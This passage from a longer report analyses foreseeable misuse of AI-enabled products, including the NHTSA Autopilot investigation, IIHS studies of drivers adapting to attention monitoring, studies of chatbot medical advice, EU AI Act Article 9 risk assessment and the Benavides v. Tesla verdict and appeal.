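Assessing malicious use separately from other misuse is useful because saboteurs adapt to safeguards. The assessment should still cover both, so a provider that classifies fraud as "not misuse" has to assess it under another category.

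### Hard cases

In June 2018 the US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sent a cease and desist letter to the seller of Autopilot Buddy. According to NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018), the device's main function was to disable the feature that warns Tesla drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek described the $199 device as just a weight that makes the wheel's sensor register a hand. Car Throttle reported with some disbelief, in *‘Autopilot Cheat’ Device Under Fire From NHTSA*, that the seller told customers it was for closed tracks only.

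A driver who hangs the weight on the wheel wants fewer interruptions, not a crash, so this is misuse rather than sabotage. It is harder to say whether a carmaker has to plan for it. GlobalSpec's *Road vehicles* reproduces the scope of the final draft of ISO 21448, which excluded feature abuse and gave a substitute hand on the wheel as its example. ISO kept the exclusion in the published scope but dropped the example. Under the AI Act's wording, using the weight is foreseeable misuse, at least once companies advertise such products. IEC's test for medical devices would lead to a similar result. The weight would not fool a camera that follows the driver's eyes, so a carmaker that relied only on the steering sensor could hardly claim to have run out of reasonable measures.

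Misuse in this technical sense can reduce harm. A doctor may deliberately use a device off-label, on a type of patient its maker did not include, because doing without it would be riskier. In a reply to a reader, the Johner Institute treated this as abnormal use that also counts as foreseeable misuse under ISO 14971. Suppose scan-reading software is intended for adults, and a junior doctor alone at night would miss 30% of fractures in teenagers without it but only 20% with it. Using it off-label would then prevent 100 missed fractures for every 1,000 teenagers with a fracture. An assessor who counts only the 200 fractures still missed would wrongly conclude that the off-label use is causing harm.

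The same software raises a different problem if the hospital decides to run every child's scan through it. The junior doctor weighs one patient's need against the alternatives, but a hospital policy applies to thousands of patients whether or not a specialist is available. Radiographers who follow the policy are doing their jobs correctly, so looking for rule-breakers will not reveal the misuse. CEN-CENELEC note that a deployer can count as a provider in certain circumstances, so a hospital that gives the software a new purpose should at least check whether it has become one.

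A deployer can also extend a tool to a new population without deciding to. If a housing development brings many young families to the area, software that once read mostly adult scans may gradually receive more scans of children. Checking the patients' ages every few months would reveal the change.

Whether a misuse is foreseeable depends partly on its probability. The Johner Institute suggests that a single occurrence is enough to make an action reasonably foreseeable. It counts a family sharing single-use lancets as a foreseeable misuse, and using a general surgical scalpel for experimental brain surgery as an unforeseeable one. Under this rule, the scalpel misuse would become foreseeable the first time a surgeon tried it, so the rule works better as a prompt to investigate than as a definition. Agarwal, who writes about risk management for medical devices, adds that behaviour predictable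 in one market may not be in another.

### The Autopilot investigation

The most detailed public evidence on misuse of an AI-enabled product comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's partial driving automation. Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation in April 2024, covers 956 crashes reported through August 2023.

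Investigators set aside 489 of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the data were insufficient. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes | Closest type of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 | Mostly indirect misuse |
| The car lost grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 | Direct misuse |
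| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 | Use error |

The last column is an interpretation, not NHTSA's own classification. Using the system on slippery roads counts as direct misuse because Tesla recommended against it. In the accidental overrides, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed without steering itself. These cases count as mode confusion, although NHTSA also considered inattention a key factor. Of the 55 overrides investigators studied in detail, 43 led to a crash in less than five seconds.

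For the frontal crashes, the investigators tried to establish how much time an attentive driver would have had to react. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that 109 of the crashes they studied in detail had enough data to measure this. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those 59. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight of the 109. A car at 100 km/h travels about 140 metres in five seconds.

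Most drivers did little in the time they had to react. In 135 incidents with usable records, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and 78% did not steer or steered only in that last second. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. Investigators who inspected the scene concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

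The drivers in these crashes had passed Tesla's checks on their engagement but were not paying enough attention to avoid a visible hazard. This is stronger evidence against the design than the number of crashes, because it shows that the checks were measuring the wrong thing.

The visibility figures can't be used to estimate how common inattention was among Autopilot users, because the investigators looked only at crashes. If drivers were distracted 5% of the time, and failed to notice half of the hazards they met while distracted and 0.5% of the rest, then out of 10,000 hazards they would hit 250 while distracted and about 48 while attentive. Distraction would account for 84% of the crashes even though it was rare. Drivers without automation also hit things they had time to see, and the investigators did not measure how often this happens in comparable conditions.

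NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate either. Tesla's cars report crashes over the mobile network, so they need coverage and an undamaged antenna to do so. Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. In national data for 2021, airbags deployed in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Tesla's published crash rates also typically count only crashes that set off such devices.

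Comparing carmakers by their number of crash reports would have been unfair to Tesla, because most of the others learned of crashes mainly when customers filed claims and may have missed even more than Tesla did. NHTSA therefore also relied on what happened in each crash and on comparisons of the designs.

Investigators who compared the designs called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot was easy to switch on and could be used in many conditions, but its checks on the driver's attention were weak. It also resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and switched Autosteer off if they persisted. The other systems that investigators tested paused lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it, which makes it easier for drivers to stay involved and gives them less reason to be confused about who is steering.

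In December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering about two million cars, to make the warnings more effective and reduce drivers' confusion about which mode was active. Tesla acknowledged in the filing that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it called the misuse foreseeable and opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem. The 13 fatal frontal crashes show that the misuse could kill, but not whether Autopilot users died more or less often per kilometre than they would have without it.

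### How drivers adapt to a safeguard

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran two field studies that each followed drivers for a month. The studies therefore also recorded the many trips that end without a crash. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes both.

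In one study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The car monitored attention by checking whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the wheel. If it detected none, it showed a reminder, then escalated to louder alarms, and finally slowed to a stop and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The volunteers drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half the time, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough. Most drivers responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended with the driver locked out, 12 of them involving the same person.

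Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Cameras in the car showed that, around the time of the reminders, drivers looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often than before. They had learned how long they could ignore a reminder and how little movement would silence it. A carmaker that tracked only escalations might have wrongly concluded that drivers were becoming more attentive.

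IIHS is cautious about how this affected safety. Long glances away from the road are more dangerous than short ones, and the reminders interrupted the long ones. But if short lapses become frequent enough, the moments of attention between them may be of little use. The study had only 14 drivers, so the percentages could be very different in a larger group.

The other study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), followed 29 volunteers, in groups of ten, ten and nine, who drove a Volvo S90. The car's Pilot Assist feature steers and controls speed but is meant to be used with both hands on the wheel. The volunteers ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the feature on than when driving unassisted. In the first two groups, the odds of distraction or hands-free driving with Pilot Assist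 were higher in the second half of the month than in the first. The last group was distracted more than 30% of the time it used the feature, right from the start.

The researchers can't tell why the last group differed. By then, Volvo had updated the steering and the attention reminders, and they had begun recruiting only people who drove a lot on motorways. Reagan and colleagues suggest that driving a lot where the feature works well may have made these drivers confident sooner. Drivers in all the groups also chose when to switch the feature on. If they did so when the road was quiet, or because they wanted to answer a message, some of the extra distraction would have occurred without Pilot Assist. Their freedom to choose would not explain the first two groups' increase over the month as easily, since they had it from the beginning.

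### Why people misuse systems

The month-long change suggests that good experience is one cause of misuse. Suppose using a motorway feature on country roads leads to a crash once in 5,000 trips. About 96% of drivers who try it 200 times will have no crash, and their experience will give them good reason to think it is safe. If 100,000 drivers each make 200 such trips, they will have about 4,000 crashes in total. Only the provider sees enough trips to know the risk, and drivers weigh the warnings in a manual against what they have seen for themselves.

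Names and marketing can create the same confidence before anyone has used the system. NHTSA concluded that the name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, and noted that other makers generally use words such as "assist" or "team". It did not test how much the name changed drivers' behaviour, and the system's design was also permissive in other ways. Still, providers presumably spend money on names to influence customers, so it would be odd for one to claim that its product's name has no effect.

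Convenience explains why people act on that confidence. The machinery standard refers to operators who take the line of least resistance, and the worker who reaches past the guard saves ten minutes every time. Pressure at work strengthens the motive. If a ward has too few nurses to answer every alarm, the technician who disables the respirator's alarms may be doing what colleagues asked. Disciplining the technician would not fix the staff shortage, and someone else would probably find another way to silence the alarms.

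Weak or misleading feedback lets misuse continue. The Tesla drivers got warnings even when they had a hand on the wheel, and they could clear a warning by nudging the wheel while looking at a phone. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, compared this to training in which people learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds. Feedback that is often wrong also gives otherwise careful drivers a reason to buy a steering-wheel weight.

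Some misuse begins with a misunderstanding. Patel, Jung and Cakir (2025), in *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver*, take two causes from ISO's guidance: false recognition, where the driver perceives the situation wrongly, and misjudgement, where the driver chooses the wrong action. Clearer displays can help with both, but they will do little to stop a driver who understands the system's limit and ignores it to finish an email.

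### Chatbots and medical advice

Misuse is harder to define for general chatbots, because their providers promote them for almost anything. When OpenAI introduced a health section in ChatGPT in January 2026, it invited people to connect their medical records but said that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. People who upload blood results and ask what they mean are using the product as invited, but if they next ask which disease explains the results, they cross the stated limit. Under the AI Act's definition of intended purpose, both the invitation and the disclaimer count as evidence of that purpose. Even if the disclaimer prevails and asking for a diagnosis counts as misuse, that misuse is highly predictable.

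ECRI, a US patient-safety non-profit, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026. It warned that patients and clinicians rely on tools that nobody has validated for medical use. In one of its tests, a chatbot wrongly approved placing an electrode for electrical surgery over the patient's shoulder blade, which could cause burns. ECRI based its ranking on expert judgement, not injury counts, so the ranking is better evidence that the hazard is plausible and widespread than that it causes more harm than the others on the list.

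Controlled studies give a better idea of what happens when people ask for advice. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name a possible condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three AI models or to a control group that could use any method they would normally use at home. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026:

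| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The AI models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. They often left out details the model needed and had trouble choosing between the several possibilities it offered. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

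The participants were not ill, and people worried about their own symptoms might describe them more fully. The models also dated from 2024, and newer ones may respond with better questions. The gap between the two rows still shows a risk in testing a model only on complete descriptions of each case. A provider that did so would have found the model good at naming conditions, but would have learned almost nothing about the people who were going to use it.

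Users may not notice when the advice is bad. In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study by Shruthi Shekar and colleagues, 300 people read medical answers written by doctors or generated by AI. They could not reliably tell the two apart, and they trusted AI answers that doctors had rated as inaccurate about as much as answers written by doctors. This resembles automation bias, but readers without medical training had little way to check the answers from the text alone.

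As with off-label use, the harm depends on what people would have done otherwise. Even an unreliable chatbot may help someone who would have ignored a dangerous symptom, by suggesting a doctor, but its reassurance could be fatal to someone who would have called an ambulance. Bean's control group represents the ordinary alternative, and the chatbots did not improve on it. A provider would have to repeat the experiment with current models to find out whether they do. It would also have to include people with poor access to a doctor, who probably have the most to gain from good advice and the least chance of having bad advice corrected.

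## Assessing misuse and deciding who must prevent it

A provider can't watch every driver, nurse or patient who uses its system, so it has to estimate in advance how people will misuse it and how much harm that will cause. It then has to decide which misuse to prevent through design and which to leave to the user to prevent. The EU's AI Act makes this a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as many AI medical devices and software that ranks job applicants.

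### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life. They must estimate the risks that arise when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in reasonably foreseeable ways, reduce those risks, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also take account of what they learn after release. The duty covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying technical information.

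These duties do not apply yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as the recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Carmakers assess misuse under vehicle regulations and, usually, ISO 21448. They do not have to follow Article 9 directly, because cars are in Section B of Annex I.

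CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on AI risk management turns Article 9 into a procedure. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), by the German engineering association VDE, describes seven steps: analyse the risks, assess them, test the system, control the risks, judge what remains, review the process, and monitor the system after release. According to CEN-CENELEC, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard does not set the acceptable level. Germany scheduled its public consultation on the draft for 11 September to 11 November 2026. The draft is not yet a harmonised standard, so following it does not give providers a legal presumption of compliance.

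### Finding the ways people misuse a system

An assessor can start by listing the user's tasks and applying guide words to each, which are short prompts for what could go wrong. ISO 21448 includes an example of this method. Applied to a motorway driving feature, with prompts invented for this example, it might produce the following list:

| Task | Prompt | Possible misuse | Where to look for evidence |
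|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the feature on | Wrong place | Using it on a country road | Location records |
| Supervising | Attention elsewhere | Reading messages | Cameras in volunteers' cars |
| Answering an alert | Right signal, wrong behaviour | Nudging the wheel without looking up | Alert records matched with video |
| Checking the car's condition | Step left out | Driving with a dirty camera | Service records |

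People will also misuse a system in ways that no prompt suggests. Interviews, complaints and online forums can reveal tricks that users teach each other, and shops may already sell devices that defeat a safeguard, as they did with the steering-wheel weight. Field data are good for counting misuse but include only what somebody thought to record. If scan-reading software doesn't log patients' ages, its provider can't tell from the logs how many children's scans it reads.

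The assessor then traces how each misuse could lead to harm. Suppose a hospital runs 2,000 children's scans a year through software meant for adults. Suppose also that 10% of the children have a fracture, the software misses 20% of those fractures, and doctors catch half of the misses. Then 20 children a year go home with an undetected fracture. Writing out the steps shows which numbers come from evidence and which are guesses. To prevent this harm, the provider could have the software reject scans of children, or the hospital could have a second doctor read them.

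### A misuse test in a driving simulator

In *Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse*, Patel and Jung (2025) tested one scenario from such a list in a driving simulator. The simulated car drives itself along a two-lane motorway in clear weather. As it moves into the left lane, it reaches a stretch without lane markings, and its camera can no longer find the edge of the lane. The car warns the driver 6.04 seconds into the run and prompts them to take over at 7.96 seconds. The driver does so by pressing a button on the steering wheel.

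Patel and Jung counted a takeover as late if it came more than 1.77 seconds after the request, and treated leaving the lane as the hazard. The driver took over without leaving the lane in 22 of 50 runs and left the lane in the other 28. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for success is about 31% to 58%, and even the upper end is far below the 90% that carmakers need for a "normally controllable" rating.

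They published five runs in detail:

| Run | Seconds from request to takeover | Left the lane? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 | No |
| 2 | 2.77 | No |
| 3 | 3.12 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.16 | Yes |
| 5 | 3.39 | Yes |

Only one driver took over promptly, and that driver still left the lane after turning the wheel by about 32 degrees, more than twice as far as in any of the other four runs. Two of the late drivers stayed in the lane. Five runs can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a carmaker should not judge an alert only by how quickly drivers respond, because a more urgent alarm might produce faster takeovers and worse steering.

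The test has two larger problems. First, every driver received the warnings, so the results don't show whether the warnings helped. To find out, a carmaker would have to randomly assign drivers to a version with or without the warnings. If 80% left the lane without warnings and 56% with them, the trial would need about 60 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Second, Patel and Jung divided the wrong way round when calculating how likely each cause was. One probability came out at 1.67, so their counts are more useful than their probabilities.

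Their definition of misuse is also broader than the one used so far. A driver who takes two seconds to respond to a request may be using the system as intended. In that case, the carmaker has to deal with a use error, and possibly with a design that gives drivers too little time.

### How much misuse adds to the risk

To combine intended use and misuse in one estimate, the assessor needs the share of use that is misuse, m, and the risk in each kind of use:

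total risk = (1 − m) × risk in intended use + m × risk in misuse

Suppose m is 5% and misuse is 20 times as risky per kilometre as intended use. If the risk in intended use is 1, the total is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95. Misuse contributes 1.00 of that, just over half, although it accounts for only one kilometre in 20. A provider that tested only intended use would underestimate the harm by almost half.

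| Share of use that is misuse | Total risk | Share of harm from misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.19 | 17% |
| 2.5% | 1.48 | 34% |
| 5% | 1.95 | 51% |
| 10% | 2.90 | 69% |

Halving misuse from 5% to 2.5% reduces the total risk by 24%. Making each misuse half as dangerous reduces it slightly more, to 1.45, because drivers who stop misusing the feature still face the ordinary risk of using it properly.

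Even that may overstate the benefit of stopping misuse. If a carmaker blocks its feature on country roads, drivers will still make those trips without it. Suppose driving a country road unassisted is six times as risky as using the feature on a motorway. Blocking the misuse entirely would then reduce the total from 1.95 to 1.25 rather than 1.

In practice, m is hard to measure. It has to be a share of use, not of users. If all drivers use a feature for the same distance, and 20% of them misuse it for a tenth of that distance, m is only 2%. m also varies between groups of drivers, as in the Volvo study.

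Automatic detection introduces errors. Suppose a camera flags 5% of driving time as misuse, detects 60% of real misuse and wrongly flags 2% of proper use. The true share of misuse is then (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or about 5.2%. If the camera wrongly flags 4% of proper use, the true share is only about 1.8%. The total risk could be 1.98 or 1.34, depending on the rate of wrong flags, which the provider may never have checked.

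As with Autopilot, crash reports alone can't show how much riskier misuse is than proper use, because that also depends on how common misuse is. If investigators find misuse in half of all crashes, misuse is 99 times as risky as proper use when it makes up 1% of all use, but only nine times as risky when it makes up 10%.

### Design, safeguards and information

The draft standard ranks measures in the same order as the ISO/IEC guide, from safer design down to information for the user. VDE says that Article 9 itself sets no such priority, but this seems too strong. The article lists design first, reserves other control measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate, and puts information and training third. Under either text, a provider would have trouble defending its reliance on the manual to prevent a misuse it could easily have designed out.

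A geographic limit is almost purely a design measure. If the car can determine its location and the feature won't start outside mapped motorways, drivers can't use it in a village, however confident they are. But the limit also prevents some safe use and depends on an up-to-date map, so it is weaker at the roadworks.

Preventing texting on the motorway requires driver monitoring instead. A camera detects texting better than a steering sensor does, but it can't show whether the driver has understood the scene. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems, including monitoring, alerts and what happens when a driver doesn't respond. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. These ratings compare designs, so they don't show how many crashes a better rating prevents.

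Lockouts give drivers a reason to respond to alerts. But one driver got most of the lockouts in the month-long Tesla study, so the penalty may have little effect on the few drivers who need it most. Locked-out drivers also have to drive the rest of the way unassisted, which helps if they then pay attention, but not if they were too tired to drive at all.

Warnings in a manual cost little, but few people read them at the moment they are tempted to misuse the system. They work best for users who would follow the limit if they knew about it, such as the driver misled by a brochure. They also help a hospital that has to write its own rules. A provider shouldn't assume a warning has reduced m without measuring m again.

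UN Regulation 171 makes several of these safeguards compulsory for systems roughly equivalent to SAE Level 2. It entered into force in September 2024 in countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. Carmakers must build systems that monitor whether drivers are holding the wheel and where they are looking. If a driver looks away for about five seconds, the car must alert them, escalate the alert if they don't respond, and eventually stop. If a driver repeatedly stops paying attention, the carmaker must ensure that they can't restart the system on the same trip. Carmakers must also report on the system's safety after approval and avoid misleading descriptions of what it can do.

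At 130 km/h, a car travels about 180 metres in those five seconds. The regulation therefore limits long lapses more than short ones, and IIHS found that drivers can learn to replace long lapses with short ones. A shorter limit would catch more lapses but also annoy drivers who are checking a mirror or reading a road sign.

### The BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise had two of the safeguards that critics wanted on Autopilot. It offers hands-free driving only on mapped motorways, and it watches the driver with a camera. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the stationary car's driver. On 3 March, another Mach-E using the system hit stationary cars on a motorway in Philadelphia, killing two people. Both crashes happened at night, and the NTSB and NHTSA opened investigations.

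A geographic limit could not have prevented either crash, because both cars were on roads where Ford allowed the system. NHTSA reported that Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to some stationary objects at 62 mph (100 km/h) or above, to avoid braking for false alarms. Drivers who were looking away were relying on the car in the situation where it was least likely to help. Part of this risk exists even when people use the system as intended, and an assessor who blamed only inattentive drivers would miss it.

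Pennsylvania authorities charged the driver in the Philadelphia crash with driving under the influence. A camera that checks only the direction of a driver's gaze may not detect a drunk driver who is facing the road. Ford could make its system check for other signs of impairment, or make the car better at handling a stationary vehicle without the driver's help. The second change would also protect sober, attentive drivers who see a dark car too late.

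The NTSB has asked for stronger safeguards for years. In 2017, after a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, it recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged. The BlueCruise crashes show that a carmaker can adopt both measures and still have a serious risk left to assess. They don't show that the measures are useless, since nobody counts the crashes they prevent.

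### Judging what remains

A provider should decide how much risk it will accept before it calculates how much remains. Otherwise it may be tempted to choose a limit that its product already meets. Suppose it decides that misuse may not push the total risk above 1.5 times the risk of intended use. The feature would exceed this limit at 5% misuse and just meet it at 2.5%. Because the camera's error rate is uncertain, the provider doesn't know whether the feature meets the limit. It could check a sample of the flagged and unflagged video by hand, or keep the feature restricted until it has a better estimate.

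The ratio alone is not enough, because making intended use safer can raise it. If an update halves the risk in intended use but leaves the risk in misuse unchanged, misuse becomes 40 times as risky as intended use. The ratio then rises from 1.95 to 2.95, although total harm falls by 24%. The provider also needs a limit on absolute risk and a comparison with what users would do without the system.

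After release, the provider should repeat its measurements on a random sample of use, because waiting for crashes to reveal a problem would take longer and lead to deaths. If misuse was 5% before an update and the update didn't change it, the provider should find about 50 cases in 1,000 randomly chosen stretches of driving, assuming it can identify them correctly. Finding 70 would be hard to explain by chance and would be a good reason to restrict the feature while engineers find out what changed.

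### Benavides v. Tesla

Regulators and standards bodies tell providers what to assess in advance, while courts decide who pays after misuse has hurt somebody, often under rules that use different categories. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, almost everyone involved agrees that the driver behaved badly, and the dispute is over what else Tesla should have done.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

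McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put the victims' losses at about $129 million and found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash* describes the verdict as the first by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot accident.

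The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a geographic limit that would have blocked Autopilot where the crash happened, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

### What Tesla had to foresee

Neither side can plausibly deny that distracted driving was foreseeable. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, even uses the long history of reckless driving as an argument. It contends that if manufacturers had to prevent every foreseeable misuse, they would become insurers for everyone injured by their products.

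Florida law takes misuse into account, but doesn't go that far. Under one test, a court asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under another, it asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and whether not using that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. The dispute therefore depends less on whether Tesla could foresee the misuse than on what it could reasonably have done about it.

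### Whether better safeguards were available

Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when the manufacturer made it. The Chamber argues that the three safeguards were not standard in 2019 and that the plaintiffs identified no car from that time that would have prevented the crash. It warns that juries may forget that a feature familiar today was new when engineers designed the older car. This is a serious point, particularly in an industry where products change every year.

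But a safeguard can be available without being common. General Motors had sold a Cadillac with a driver-facing camera and a limit to mapped motorways since 2017, the year of the NTSB's recommendations to Tesla and the other carmakers. That makes the case for the camera and the geographic limit fairly strong. It doesn't strengthen the case for the third safeguard, braking for hazards outside the lane, which is technically harder.

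The third safeguard also has the clearest drawback. A car that brakes for objects beside its path may brake for harmless ones, and the driver behind may not stop in time. The Chamber says engineers and regulators, not juries, should weigh such risks. Ford's decision about stationary objects involved a similar trade-off. A geographic limit has less of this risk because it prevents the feature from starting and doesn't make the car do anything sudden.

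### Whether they would have prevented the crash

Tesla's best argument on causation is that McGee had his foot on the accelerator. Pressing the pedal overrides the cruise control's braking, so in that respect he had taken control back from the car. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that he was the sole cause of the injuries. On this view, Autopilot was irrelevant because a driver who speeds through a junction while searching the floor would have crashed in any car.

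The plaintiffs reply that McGee searched the floor because he trusted Autopilot. They say the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled him about the system's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If they are right, a geographic limit could have prevented the crash without stopping the car, by making it clear to him that he was driving, but it would not have helped if he would have reached for the phone anyway.

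Judging whether the camera would have helped requires different evidence. An alert after five seconds of looking away would have helped only if the driver had been looking down for longer than that and still had time to brake when it came. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary for law students, describes a further allegation, that the car detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and a pedestrian but neither alerted the driver nor braked. An alert based on those detections would not have required monitoring his eyes.

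Nobody can rerun the crash without Autopilot, but a carmaker could come closer to an answer by comparing how often drivers on the same roads pick up a dropped object with such a feature on and off. For a single driver, a jury has to rely on testimony and the car's data, and in this case access to the data was disputed. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had said did not exist. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, but the sanction gives the jury's distrust some support.

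### Whether warnings were enough

Tesla pointed to the owner's manual and to on-screen messages telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Under Florida law, manufacturers need not warn of obvious dangers, and the Chamber says that few dangers are more obvious than driving through a stop sign while looking for a phone. It also says that more warnings would lead people to ignore them all.

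This argument is convincing about an ordinary car, but the plaintiffs say McGee misunderstood how much the car would do for him, which is less obvious. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes a 2016 Tesla video stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to have been staged. A provider can't easily rely on a manual that tells drivers to supervise constantly if its own video presents supervision as a formality.

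### Sharing responsibility

The driver's fault doesn't rule out fault by the carmaker. McGee could have prevented the crash by watching the road, and if the plaintiffs are right about the safeguards, Tesla could have prevented it by installing them. In that case, each could have prevented all of the harm, so the jury's 67% and 33% must be judgements about how far each fell short of what was reasonable, not measurements of how much each physically contributed.

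The split of liability also affects whether carmakers install safety equipment. Suppose a camera costs $50 per car and a company sells a million cars. The cameras cost $50 million and prevent 20 crashes that would each cause $5 million in losses, saving the public $100 million. If courts make the company pay a third of those losses, the cameras save it only about $33 million, so it has no financial reason to install them. The drivers who owe the rest may never be able to pay it. Punitive damages can give the company a financial reason to install the cameras, or a regulation can require them.

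Tesla's supporters worry about the opposite mistake, making carmakers pay so much in damages that they may remove features that prevent more crashes than they cause. A carmaker pays damages for some of the people who get hurt, but earns nothing for the people its driver-assistance features save. The Chamber notes that Tesla might have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers, in Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026), that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products.

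Both effects are possible, and which is larger depends on whether the feature saves lives overall. NHTSA could not establish whether Autopilot does. The innovation argument is also a weaker objection to requiring a camera or a geographic limit than to banning the feature, because a carmaker can add either one and keep selling the feature.

### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She found that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. On 9 July, the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief asking the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to remove or at least reduce the punitive damages.

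Florida limits punitive damages in such cases to three times the compensatory damages. The judge applied that limit to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla and the states say the limit should be based only on Tesla's own share. The Chamber gives the example of a company that is 1% responsible for losses of $1 million. Its share would be $10,000, yet under the judge's method it could face punitive damages of $3 million. The Chamber also argues that the US Constitution may limit punitive damages to an amount equal to Tesla's share.

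| If the appeals court | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds everything | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| Limits them to an amount equal to Tesla's share | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| Removes them | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |
| Enters judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Tesla's case against punitive damages looks stronger than its case against being held liable at all. Florida allows punitive damages only for conduct close to criminal recklessness. A state appeals court had already rejected them in a lawsuit over another 2019 Autopilot crash, noting that Tesla's features met industry standards and that the company had repeatedly warned against misuse (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). The plaintiffs in *Benavides* had different evidence,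 and the jury accepted it, but an appeals court could still decide that it fell short of Florida's standard.

The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported that Tesla was again urging the court to throw out the verdict. Florida's legislators may also change the rules for later cases. A bill limiting the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

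## Deliberate sabotage by outsiders and insiders

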